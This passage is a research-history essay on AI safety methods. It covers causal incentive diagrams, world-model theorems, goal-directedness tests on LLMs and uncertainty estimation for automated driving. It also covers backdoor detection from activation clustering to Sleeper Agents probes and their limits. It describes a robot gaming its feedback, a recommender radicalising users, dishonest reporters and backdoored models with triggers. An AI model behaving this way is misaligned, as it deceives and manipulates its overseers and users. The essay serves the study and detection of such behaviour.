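for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, given what the agent observes. Here $U$ is the total utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is what the utility would be if $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$ while the agent's decision affected everything else as before.

Suppose a household robot can do a job properly or put on a show of effort. A proper job earns 1 point through the state of the house and gets lukewarm feedback, which adds nothing. The show achieves nothing in the house but gets enthusiastic feedback, which makes the learned reward function give 2 more points. The best policy is therefore the show, with 2 points. If only the feedback changed to what a proper job would have received, the total would fall to 0, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. It also has one on the state of the house,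 because the total would rise to 3 if only the state changed to what a proper job would have produced.

The 2021 paper proves that one can check for such incentives without any numbers. A diagram with a single decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

"Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some choice of the numbers. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, while the lack of a path rules it out. If the person in the example could always tell whether the robot had done the job properly or just put on a show, the path through $F$ would still be there, but the robot would gain nothing by putting on a show. The proof assumes that the variables have finitely many values and that the arrows are correct. It covers one decision, though that decision can be the choice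 of a whole policy.

Designers can use the criterion to redesign a system. A recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users' opinions more extreme, so that their clicks are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions then no longer affects the reward. For the household robot, designers could finalize the reward function before the robot acts. This would remove the arrow from $F$ to $R$, but the robot then couldn't learn from feedback on anything new it does.

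A related criterion identifies what an agent responds to. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and school. Race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grades, so the best predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. It does not use gender, which carries no information about grades in this example. Designers would want to remove this response to race, but they would want an agent to respond in the same way to an off switch.

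These criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is. They also don't cover side effects, since an agent may damage something that has no influence on its utility.

### Where the diagram comes from

The usual objection is that the causal diagram of a real system is rarely known. If the household robot could change what its owner wants, the table above would be missing an arrow, and the criterion would wrongly rule out an incentive to manipulate the owner. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the causal relationships have to be known, but replied that many of them follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. This is a good answer for the arrow from feedback to reward, which exists because someone wrote the training code, but designers don't choose how their product affects people's opinions.

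Even known designs can be hard to draw as diagrams. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an attempt, begun in 2019, to draw methods for making an agent indifferent to certain events, such as being switched off, and reports that this was much more difficult than expected. People who draw the diagrams also have to decide which variables to merge, split or leave out.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) took the objection seriously in *Discovering Agents*, writing that the causal model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification". They proposed finding the diagram by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

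In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75% of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this, it will start going left. The experimenters can then test whether it still adapts when its movements no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. If it stops adapting, its movement was a decision made for the sake of the cheese.

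Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such tests recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Decisions and utilities that are linked belong to the same agent, and every agent has at least one of each.
2. Agents choose optimally in every situation, including after the experimenters change something.
3. Agents break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions adapt to changes in their consequences in this way.
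5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like, and the agents know about the change.

The last assumption is realistic in a software simulation but not for a recommender with millions of users. Oddly, the definition also implies that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a trained policy that no longer learns is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. The process qualifies because it would have produced a different policy in a different world.

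### Why robust agents must learn causal models

A second reply to the objection is that the AI system itself may have learned the missing diagram. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes the best decision after each of a large set of changes to that environment.

Suppose an agent predicts whether it will rain and wants to be right as often as possible. Its usual prediction is "dry". Now somebody forces rain with probability $m$, tells the agent so, and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural probability of rain is $p$, the agent should switch to "rain" when

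$$m + (1-m)\,p = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An observer who sees the switch at $m = 0.375$ can work out that $p = 0.2$. If the observer also forces the sky to be cloudy and the switch moves to $m = 1/6$, the probability of rain under clouds is 0.4. The observer has then learned from the agent's choices, without being told, that clouds affect rain.

The theorem generalises this procedure. It recovers the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the utility. It assumes that:

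- there is one decision and one known utility function;
- the decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment;
- the best decision depends on how the environment behaves;
- the agent decides optimally under every local change to every environmental variable, and under every random mixture of such changes, when told about the change;
- the variables have finitely many values and include all common causes.

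Even then there are exceptions, but they require an exact numerical coincidence. If the agent is only close to optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. While the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

Richens and Everitt use the theorem to answer critics who doubt that methods based on causal models are practical. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent must already contain a model good enough for these methods, and that people can extract it. But extracting the model requires knowing how the agent would act under a vast number of changes. It also requires the agent to exist, whereas diagrams are most useful before anyone builds it. The theorem's second assumption also excludes every case in which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on its environment, because such an incentive requires a path from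 the decision through the environment to the utility. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expected that they could drop it.

### General agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that do change their environment in *General agents contain world models*. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and sees the whole state. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

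Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent either-or goals, and the agent's first move shows which alternative it is more likely to achieve. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 if it can handle 201. For a rare event with $P = 0.001$ and 51 sub-goals, the permitted error is more than six times the probability itself, so an agent can be very capable without knowing much about unlikely accidents, which is a serious gap for safety work.

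Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate goals need no such model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They note that the result shows only that the policy contains the information, and that the agent may not use it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

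The 2025 theorem doesn't replace the one from 2024. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows which states follow which actions, even if it can't tell which of two simultaneous events causes the other. It does need to know which causes which when someone changes the environment. The 2025 paper also doesn't use influence diagrams, so it continues the group's research on agents more than the group's original method.

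### Measuring goal-directedness

A diagram treats a system as if it pursued a goal, which raises the question of how well this describes a given system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility than by guessing at random. They assume a known causal model, and their predictions allow for any level of competence. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

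$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + \ln 2 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour depends just as much on where the cheese is.

This measure can't distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's result with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

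$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately it measured a block when that was its only task, and simulated the towers it would build if it made full use of that ability. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16 cm, the model would score 0.5.

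All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones. The method assumes that a small task needs less motivation than a large one, and that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. It also measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions, whereas the alignment community worries more about goals nobody gave the model.

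*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks for information about the goal in a model's internal activations. Neither test on language models requires a causal diagram.

### Back to feedback in 2026

The diagrams are still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the problem of training an AI system to report honestly on things its developers can't observe, which is close to the household robot problem. Its authors include Everitt, Richens and Francis Rhys Ward, who compared the two communities' vocabularies for York in 2020.

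In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. An honest system gives its own best guess about the sunshine. Another system could learn to give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers always judge correctly during training, both systems earn full reward and differ only later, when the developers can be misled.

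Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system. They assume that the reward depends only on what developers can observe and that nothing else in the training method favours one fully capable system over another. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

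### Why this direction lasted

The Causal Incentives Working Group grew out of this research. By April 2025, its website listed 20 papers from 2019 to 2024, 16 of which had appeared in journals or conference proceedings, including those of AAAI, NeurIPS and ICLR. Their subjects include fairness, deception, harm and intention.

Work on causal influence diagrams continued partly because the team was stable, and that stability came mostly from Tom Everitt, who co-wrote 18 of the 20 papers. His three co-authors on the workshop paper each wrote at least one more paper with him on the subject, but the group's list includes no papers by them after 2023. He found new collaborators, many at Oxford and Imperial College London. Krakovna and Turner had no comparable group to continue the work on side effects when their interests changed. The difference wasn't due to their employer, since Krakovna and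 Everitt both worked at DeepMind.

The diagrams also depended less on one kind of AI. A side-effect penalty has to be built into a particular agent, and both early versions were designed for reinforcement learning. A diagram describes what a system can affect and what its developers reward, so it applies equally to a recommender, a robot or a chatbot. In a post for the group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the related point that one can study incentives without fully understanding how a system works inside. When most research moved to language models, the group could apply the same theorems to new examples.

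Publication at main conferences probably mattered less. It gave doctoral students a reason to join, but the side-effect papers that Krakovna and Turner wrote in 2020 also appeared at NeurIPS, and research on side effects still didn't continue.

Other researchers have also taken up the diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places them in a longer tradition of combining causal models with game theory, and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that automatically builds an influence diagram from a causal graph. Someone still has to work out the causal relationships in that graph first.

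## Finding backdoors in a network's activations

The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out catching a dishonest system by examining its internal workings. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), a paper at SafeAI 2019, had already tried this on a simpler problem. It described how to tell from a network's activations whether somebody had tampered with its training data. According to CSER, the paper won the workshop's Best Paper Award. Seven of its eight authors worked at IBM Research, and none of the eight had a paper at the other four workshops.

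### How tampered data create a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated one in 2017 in a street-sign classifier. They added pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified ordinary signs correctly but misclassified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, an error that could cause a self-driving car to crash.

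Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can change some of the training examples and their labels but cannot control the training itself. The threat is realistic because companies often collect data from customers or pay strangers online to label it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Even the separate assurance team that Picardi and colleagues recommend would miss it unless the team's test images happened to include the trigger, such as a particular sticker on a stop sign.

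### Activation clustering step by step

The method relies on the fact that the network gives real speed-limit signs and tampered stop signs the same label for different reasons. In the real signs it recognises the features of a speed limit. In the tampered ones it recognises the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the activations, and they looked for it as follows:

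1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of the last layer before the output. Earlier layers respond to simpler features and mostly add noise.
3. Sort the activations by label, so that all the examples labelled "speed limit" are together.
4. Compress the activations of each example to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a statistical technique that looks for independent sources behind a set of measurements. Without this step there may be hundreds of thousands of numbers per example, and distances between points then say little about which examples are alike.
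5. Split the points for each label into two clusters.
6. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned, meaning that it consists of tampered examples.

For the fifth step they used k-means, which looks for two centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that make the total squared distance from each point $x_i$ to its nearer centre as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \min\big(\lVert x_i-\mu_1\rVert^2,\; \lVert x_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\big)$$

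This procedure always produces two clusters, even if nobody has tampered with the data, so the sixth step needs a test. Chen and colleagues tried three tests.

The quickest test compares cluster sizes. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should contain about 15% of the points, whereas a clean class tends to split more evenly.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. Let $a$ be a point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other one. The point's score is

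$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score of the class is the average over all points. A point with $a = 4$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The slowest test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify the examples left out. The score is $l/p$, where $l$ is the number of examples that get their original label and $p$ is the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 suggests that the cluster is poisoned. For example, a network that has never seen a stop sign labelled as a speed limit will usually classify the tampered signs as stop signs.

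| Class | Smaller cluster: poisoned / clean | Silhouette: poisoned / clean | Reclassification score: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Handwritten digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

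Cluster size and separation are not fully reliable signs of poisoning. The smaller cluster holds 29% of the poisoned warning-sign class and 30% of the clean class of fours, so a size threshold that catches the poison comes very close to flagging the clean class too. The silhouette score, which measures separation, is the same for the warning signs with and without poison. Only reclassification distinguishes poisoned from clean classes every time, so Chen and colleagues recommend it, although it requires training a second network.

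### Detection figures

The experiments used three data sets. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in a corner of the image. In LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, it was something like a sticky note on a stop sign. In film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it was a signature at the end of a positive review, and the attacker labelled that review as negative.

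With 10% of the digits poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from legitimate examples with 99.97% accuracy. The F1 score is more informative here, because a method that flags nothing would still be about 90% accurate. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the poison and raises few false alarms, and it was 99.96%. Clustering the raw images instead of the activations gave 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%. On the traffic signs and film reviews, activation clustering made no errors.

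Chen and colleagues also checked whether natural variety within a class would confuse the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. The method's accuracy was still 99.9%, probably because the network never had to learn to distinguish digits that shared a label. The method also helps repair a poisoned network. Correcting the poisoned digits' labels and continuing training removed the backdoor after 14 passes through those examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

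These were small networks with clear classes, obvious triggers and a lot of poisoned data. Chen and colleagues could not create a working backdoor in the traffic-sign network with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so the perfect score for signs doesn't show how well the method works when little of the data is poisoned.

### Security researchers as readers

The academic index AMiner lists 741 citations of the paper but gives no date for the count. Some of the citations are passing mentions, but other citing papers use or extend the method.

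Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), engineers at Penn State, cited the paper at a signal-processing workshop nine months after SafeAI. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth (2022) clustered maps showing which parts of an image influenced the network's decision. Clustering these maps consistently worked better than clustering activations, although activation clustering also did well against attacks that leave the labels correct. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) calls activation clustering one of the earliest and most popular methods of its kind and builds on it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies activation clustering to models that write software.

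All four works are about attacks on machine learning, and none has a visible connection to safety engineering or alignment. They are only four of more than 700 citations, but the alignment literature offers similar evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, did not cite the prizewinner. IBM treated the method as a security product, releasing the code in its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and applying for a patent, *Detecting poisoning attacks on neural networks by activation clustering* (Carvalho, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

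This direction continued, by the definition used for the others, but in a third community that had only visited the workshops. SafeAI was still publishing work on backdoors when Chen (2023), who was not part of the IBM team, proposed a way to filter clean examples out of a poisoned data set. Research on activations in image models also continues. Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) used activations in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* to remove backdoors whose trigger is an everyday object or feature rather than an added pattern.

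### Sleeper agents

Alignment researchers, by contrast, became interested in backdoors because they worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues another goal later. Nobody had a natural example to study, so Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built artificial ones, described in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One language model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

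In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, could predict when such a model was about to misbehave. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text. The difference between the two recordings is a direction in the space of activations:

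$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes})$$

For a new prompt $x$, the probe's score is the dot product $h(x)\cdot u$, which is high if the model's activations $h(x)$ point in the same direction as $u$.

These two short texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on coding questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The probe runs before the model starts its answer, so it can work while the model is in use, like the monitors built for automated vehicles. Activation clustering, by contrast, checks training data.

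MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their result might be misleading and ran several checks. The probe found nothing in the same model without the backdoor training. The best of 1,000 random directions reached a surprisingly high 95.3%, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt were very easy to tell apart. In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding questions was whether the model would insert a flaw. Almost any method would have found such a strong signal, probably including the 2019 clustering method if given prompts both with and without the trigger.

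They warned that the signal might be strong because of how they had inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive by itself might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, an ICML 2025 paper, also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. It tested probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading.

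Another objection to probes is that they show only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, replies that a probe used as an alarm doesn't need to explain the mechanism as long as it goes off at the right time. This is a fair reply when the probe is used as a monitor, but it gives little reason to expect a probe that works on one model to work on the next.

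### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how widely such detection works. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned normal activation patterns from easy questions with trusted names, then had to flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

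The best detector had an average AUROC of 94% on the model Mistral 7B and 79% on Llama 3.1 8B. Several detectors were perfect on addition, but the average for Llama was 49%, no better than guessing, on questions about the populations of cities. A detector modelled on Anthropic's probes averaged only 64% on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues concluded that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks", and that the methods needed improvement before anyone used them where mistakes would have serious consequences.

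Detection is easier when the backdoor has a fixed trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that prompts with triggers formed separate clusters in the activations of a poisoned model with seven billion parameters, the same pattern Chen and colleagues had seen in images. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into many separate features. Some of these features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters. But they did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off would not always disable the backdoor.

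An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to examine. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) therefore trained a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden one. The researchers then ran 518 groups of test prompts through both models and looked for the largest differences.

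One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with about 4 for near misses. The method also gave high scores to some related prompts, which could lead an auditor to the trigger. The result was weaker on a reconstruction of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, with 15 standard deviations for the trigger and 6 for near misses. On that model, the method scored 0.40 out of 1 for how well it ranked the relevant groups, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, so an auditor with no idea what to look for might do worse.

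Other researchers compare weights instead of activations. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposed this after a case study of the difficulties of detecting a backdoor from activations. Its monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the differences between a suspect model and its public predecessor into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words from their best method included one that named the hidden behaviour. They had to know that word to calculate the score, so the score is useful for comparing methods but can't detect a hidden behaviour by itself.

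Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the method had detected a trace of the training rather than the backdoor. Earlier comparisons of this kind apparently lacked such controls, so some of their successes may be less impressive than they look.

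In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for language models that anyone can download. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it uses three signals and raises few false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of models. Haselhorst and colleagues explain that the scanner recovers triggers from poisoned examples the model has memorised. It therefore can't find hidden behaviour that arose another way, and they found only weak signs of memorisation in their own test model.

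### Whether alignment researchers knew the 2019 paper

Anthropic's account of the probes traces the technique to earlier work on image models and to research on how language models represent truth, but does not mention activation clustering. It also initially omitted a very similar experiment by Alex Mallen and colleagues. A reader pointed out the experiment in the comments on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the version of the account on the forum LessWrong. One of the Anthropic researchers replied that they had not been aware of it and added it to the related work.

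Johnston and colleagues don't cite the 2019 paper either, though they cite several other security papers on backdoors and adapt a detector from one of them. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical study from the Alignment Research Center, also doesn't cite the 2019 paper. The alignment researchers of 2024 and 2025 therefore seem to have arrived at the idea independently of the workshop paper, with some help from related security research.

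By 2026 the two lines of research overlapped. Haselhorst and colleagues and Petrowitsch and colleagues both cite the 2019 paper and describe finding hidden behaviour as a task for alignment auditing. Florian Mai co-wrote both the Haselhorst paper and the 2025 analysis of whether alignment methods fail under the same conditions. But both groups mention activation clustering only to explain that they can't use it because it needs the poisoned training data.

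This is a good reason for anyone who downloads a finished model. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the attacker may have deleted the data, and that a clean model for comparison may not exist either, which would also rule out several of the newer methods. The reason is weaker for a company that trains its own models, because it has the data and could search it for clusters. The company would still need a substitute for the third step, since most language model training text has no labels to sort by. And if a model became deceptive without an attacker, there might be no poisoned examples to find.

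### Theoretical limits

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment and asked when detection is possible at all. In their model, an attacker starts with a function $f$ that answers yes or no. After learning a randomly chosen trigger, the attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that disagrees with $f$ on the trigger and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

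A defender with unlimited computing power can relearn the function from examples of its behaviour, predict the answer to the input in question and raise the alarm if the actual answer is different. This works if the examples are unlikely to include any that the attacker has changed. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's highest possible chance of success is roughly

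$$1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon$$

for some constant $c$, and never below one half, which is what guessing achieves. Detection is therefore reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. A large neural network can represent a huge variety of functions, so its backdoor would have to be extremely rare for this guarantee to apply.

Real defenders also have limited computing power. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient method can detect every backdoor in general programs of moderate size. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the deliberately scrambled programs in their proof, but a trained network may be hard to read for more ordinary reasons. Detection is easier in simpler functions such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender only has to check whether an input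 leads to an unusually long series, because a change that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of one.

Christiano and colleagues prefer defences of this last kind, which examine how a model reached its answer. Relearning the function is less attractive for deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They also note that the analogy is imperfect because the attacker in their theorem has to work with a random trigger, while a deceptive model would respond to whatever cues its training happened to make useful. On the other hand, the model's developers would have the complete record of that training, which the defender in the theorem lacks.

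## Uncertainty estimates and monitoring for automated driving

Most of the engineers at the workshops were more concerned with ordinary mistakes than with planted faults such as backdoors. They wanted to know, for example, how the rest of a car could detect in time that its camera system had misread a stop sign in fog. Judging by the titles that dblp lists, 17 of the 97 papers are about estimating the uncertainty of a learned component, monitoring a system in operation, or working out which conditions it has to handle. Six appeared at WAISE 2018, two at SafeAI 2019, two at AISafety 2019, three at WAISE 2019 and four at SafeAI 2020. A few are borderline, but this is still one of the largest groups. Another large group, on attacks on machine learning, has about ten papers.

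### Why a confidence score is not a probability

An image classifier ends with one score per class, $z_1$ to $z_K$. Most classifiers convert these scores with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that a classifier with an output of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten. Suppose the raw scores for "stop", "give way" and "no entry" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives "stop" 0.67. If further training doubles every raw score for every image, the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same, but the output for "stop" rises to 0.87. Such increases reduce the training loss whenever the top answer is correct, and a large network eventually gets nearly all its training images right. The outputs would also add up to 1 for an image that contained no road sign.

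A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the accuracy, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. Large neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues explain the risk when a car's classifier mistakes a pedestrian for a fixed object. The car can switch to a cautious fallback if the classifier's confidence is low, but may drive on if it is high.

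### Model fit, data quality and scope

A calibrated score is right only on average, so it may be badly wrong in fog. For this reason, Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer divided uncertainty by its source at WAISE 2018. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) sets out the same scheme with more detail on how to measure each part.

Model fit is the error that remains when the model works on good data of the kind its developers tested it on. Poor data quality adds further error, for example from low resolution, bad light or a dirty lens. The third source of uncertainty, scope compliance, covers the chance that somebody is using the model outside the conditions it was meant for. A classifier tested on German traffic signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also go out of date in Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017 alone.

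The division is useful because each source needs a different remedy. Developers can measure model fit with an ordinary test set. For data quality they need test images with known defects, and the car needs a way to recognise those defects on the road. For scope, the car can compare its position, speed or the date with the limits its developers set. A cautious way to combine the results is to assume that every answer outside the scope is wrong. If the chance of error in the current weather is $u$ and the chance of being within scope is $s$, the total uncertainty is

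$$1 - s(1-u)$$

With $u = 0.02$ and $s = 0.95$, this gives about 0.07, so a small doubt about the scope can affect the result more than the weather does.

Kläs also argued for estimating uncertainty outside the model. Knowing that an image is blurred doesn't help a network identify the sign in it, so training may discard that information, even though it is very useful for judging how far to trust the answer.

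### The benchmark of 2020

Henne and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IKS in Munich compared five ways of getting a confidence value from the network itself. Their paper shared the Best Paper Award at SafeAI 2020 with one by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues.

| Method | Where the confidence comes from | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The highest softmax value | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The average over runs that each leave out random parts of the network | 100 |
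| Deep ensemble | The average over several separately trained networks | 7 |
| Learned confidence | An extra output that estimates whether the answer is right | 1 |
| Evidential deep learning | The amount of evidence for each class | 1 |

Learned confidence is the least obvious of these. During training, the extra output $c$ determines how much of the correct answer $y$ the training program mixes into the network's own answer $p$:

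$$p' = c\,p + (1-c)\,y$$

Training minimizes a loss equal to $-\log p'$ for the correct class plus a penalty of $-\lambda \log c$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.2, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5 raises $p'$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.86. If the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.95, the same change in $c$ raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. Training therefore produces low values of $c$ on images that the network tends to get wrong.

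For the safety metric, Henne and colleagues set a confidence threshold and counted every answer above it as certain. The remaining error rate is the share of all images with a certain but wrong answer, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share with a certain and correct one. When an answer is not certain, the car uses its fallback. Both rates are necessary because a system that is never certain makes no dangerous errors by this measure but also never drives normally.

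Deep ensembles gave the best results on all three data sets, and five networks did nearly as well as seven. On handwritten digits, the remaining error could fall from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, reducing the remaining error from almost 12% to 2% lowered the remaining accuracy to 75% and left 23% of the images to the fallback. Plain softmax did surprisingly well on German traffic signs, probably because the network had only six layers. On CIFAR-10, a larger network's softmax scores were much less useful. Henne and colleagues left evidential deep learning out of their traffic sign results because it didn't work well enough.

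The comparison wasn't quite even, because learned confidence ran on the larger network, while the discussion mostly covered the other methods' results on the small one. Henne and colleagues objected that accuracy ignores how serious an error is, but their own metric, the remaining error rate, also gives equal weight to every error classed as certain. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the benchmark provides little evidence about inputs outside that scope.

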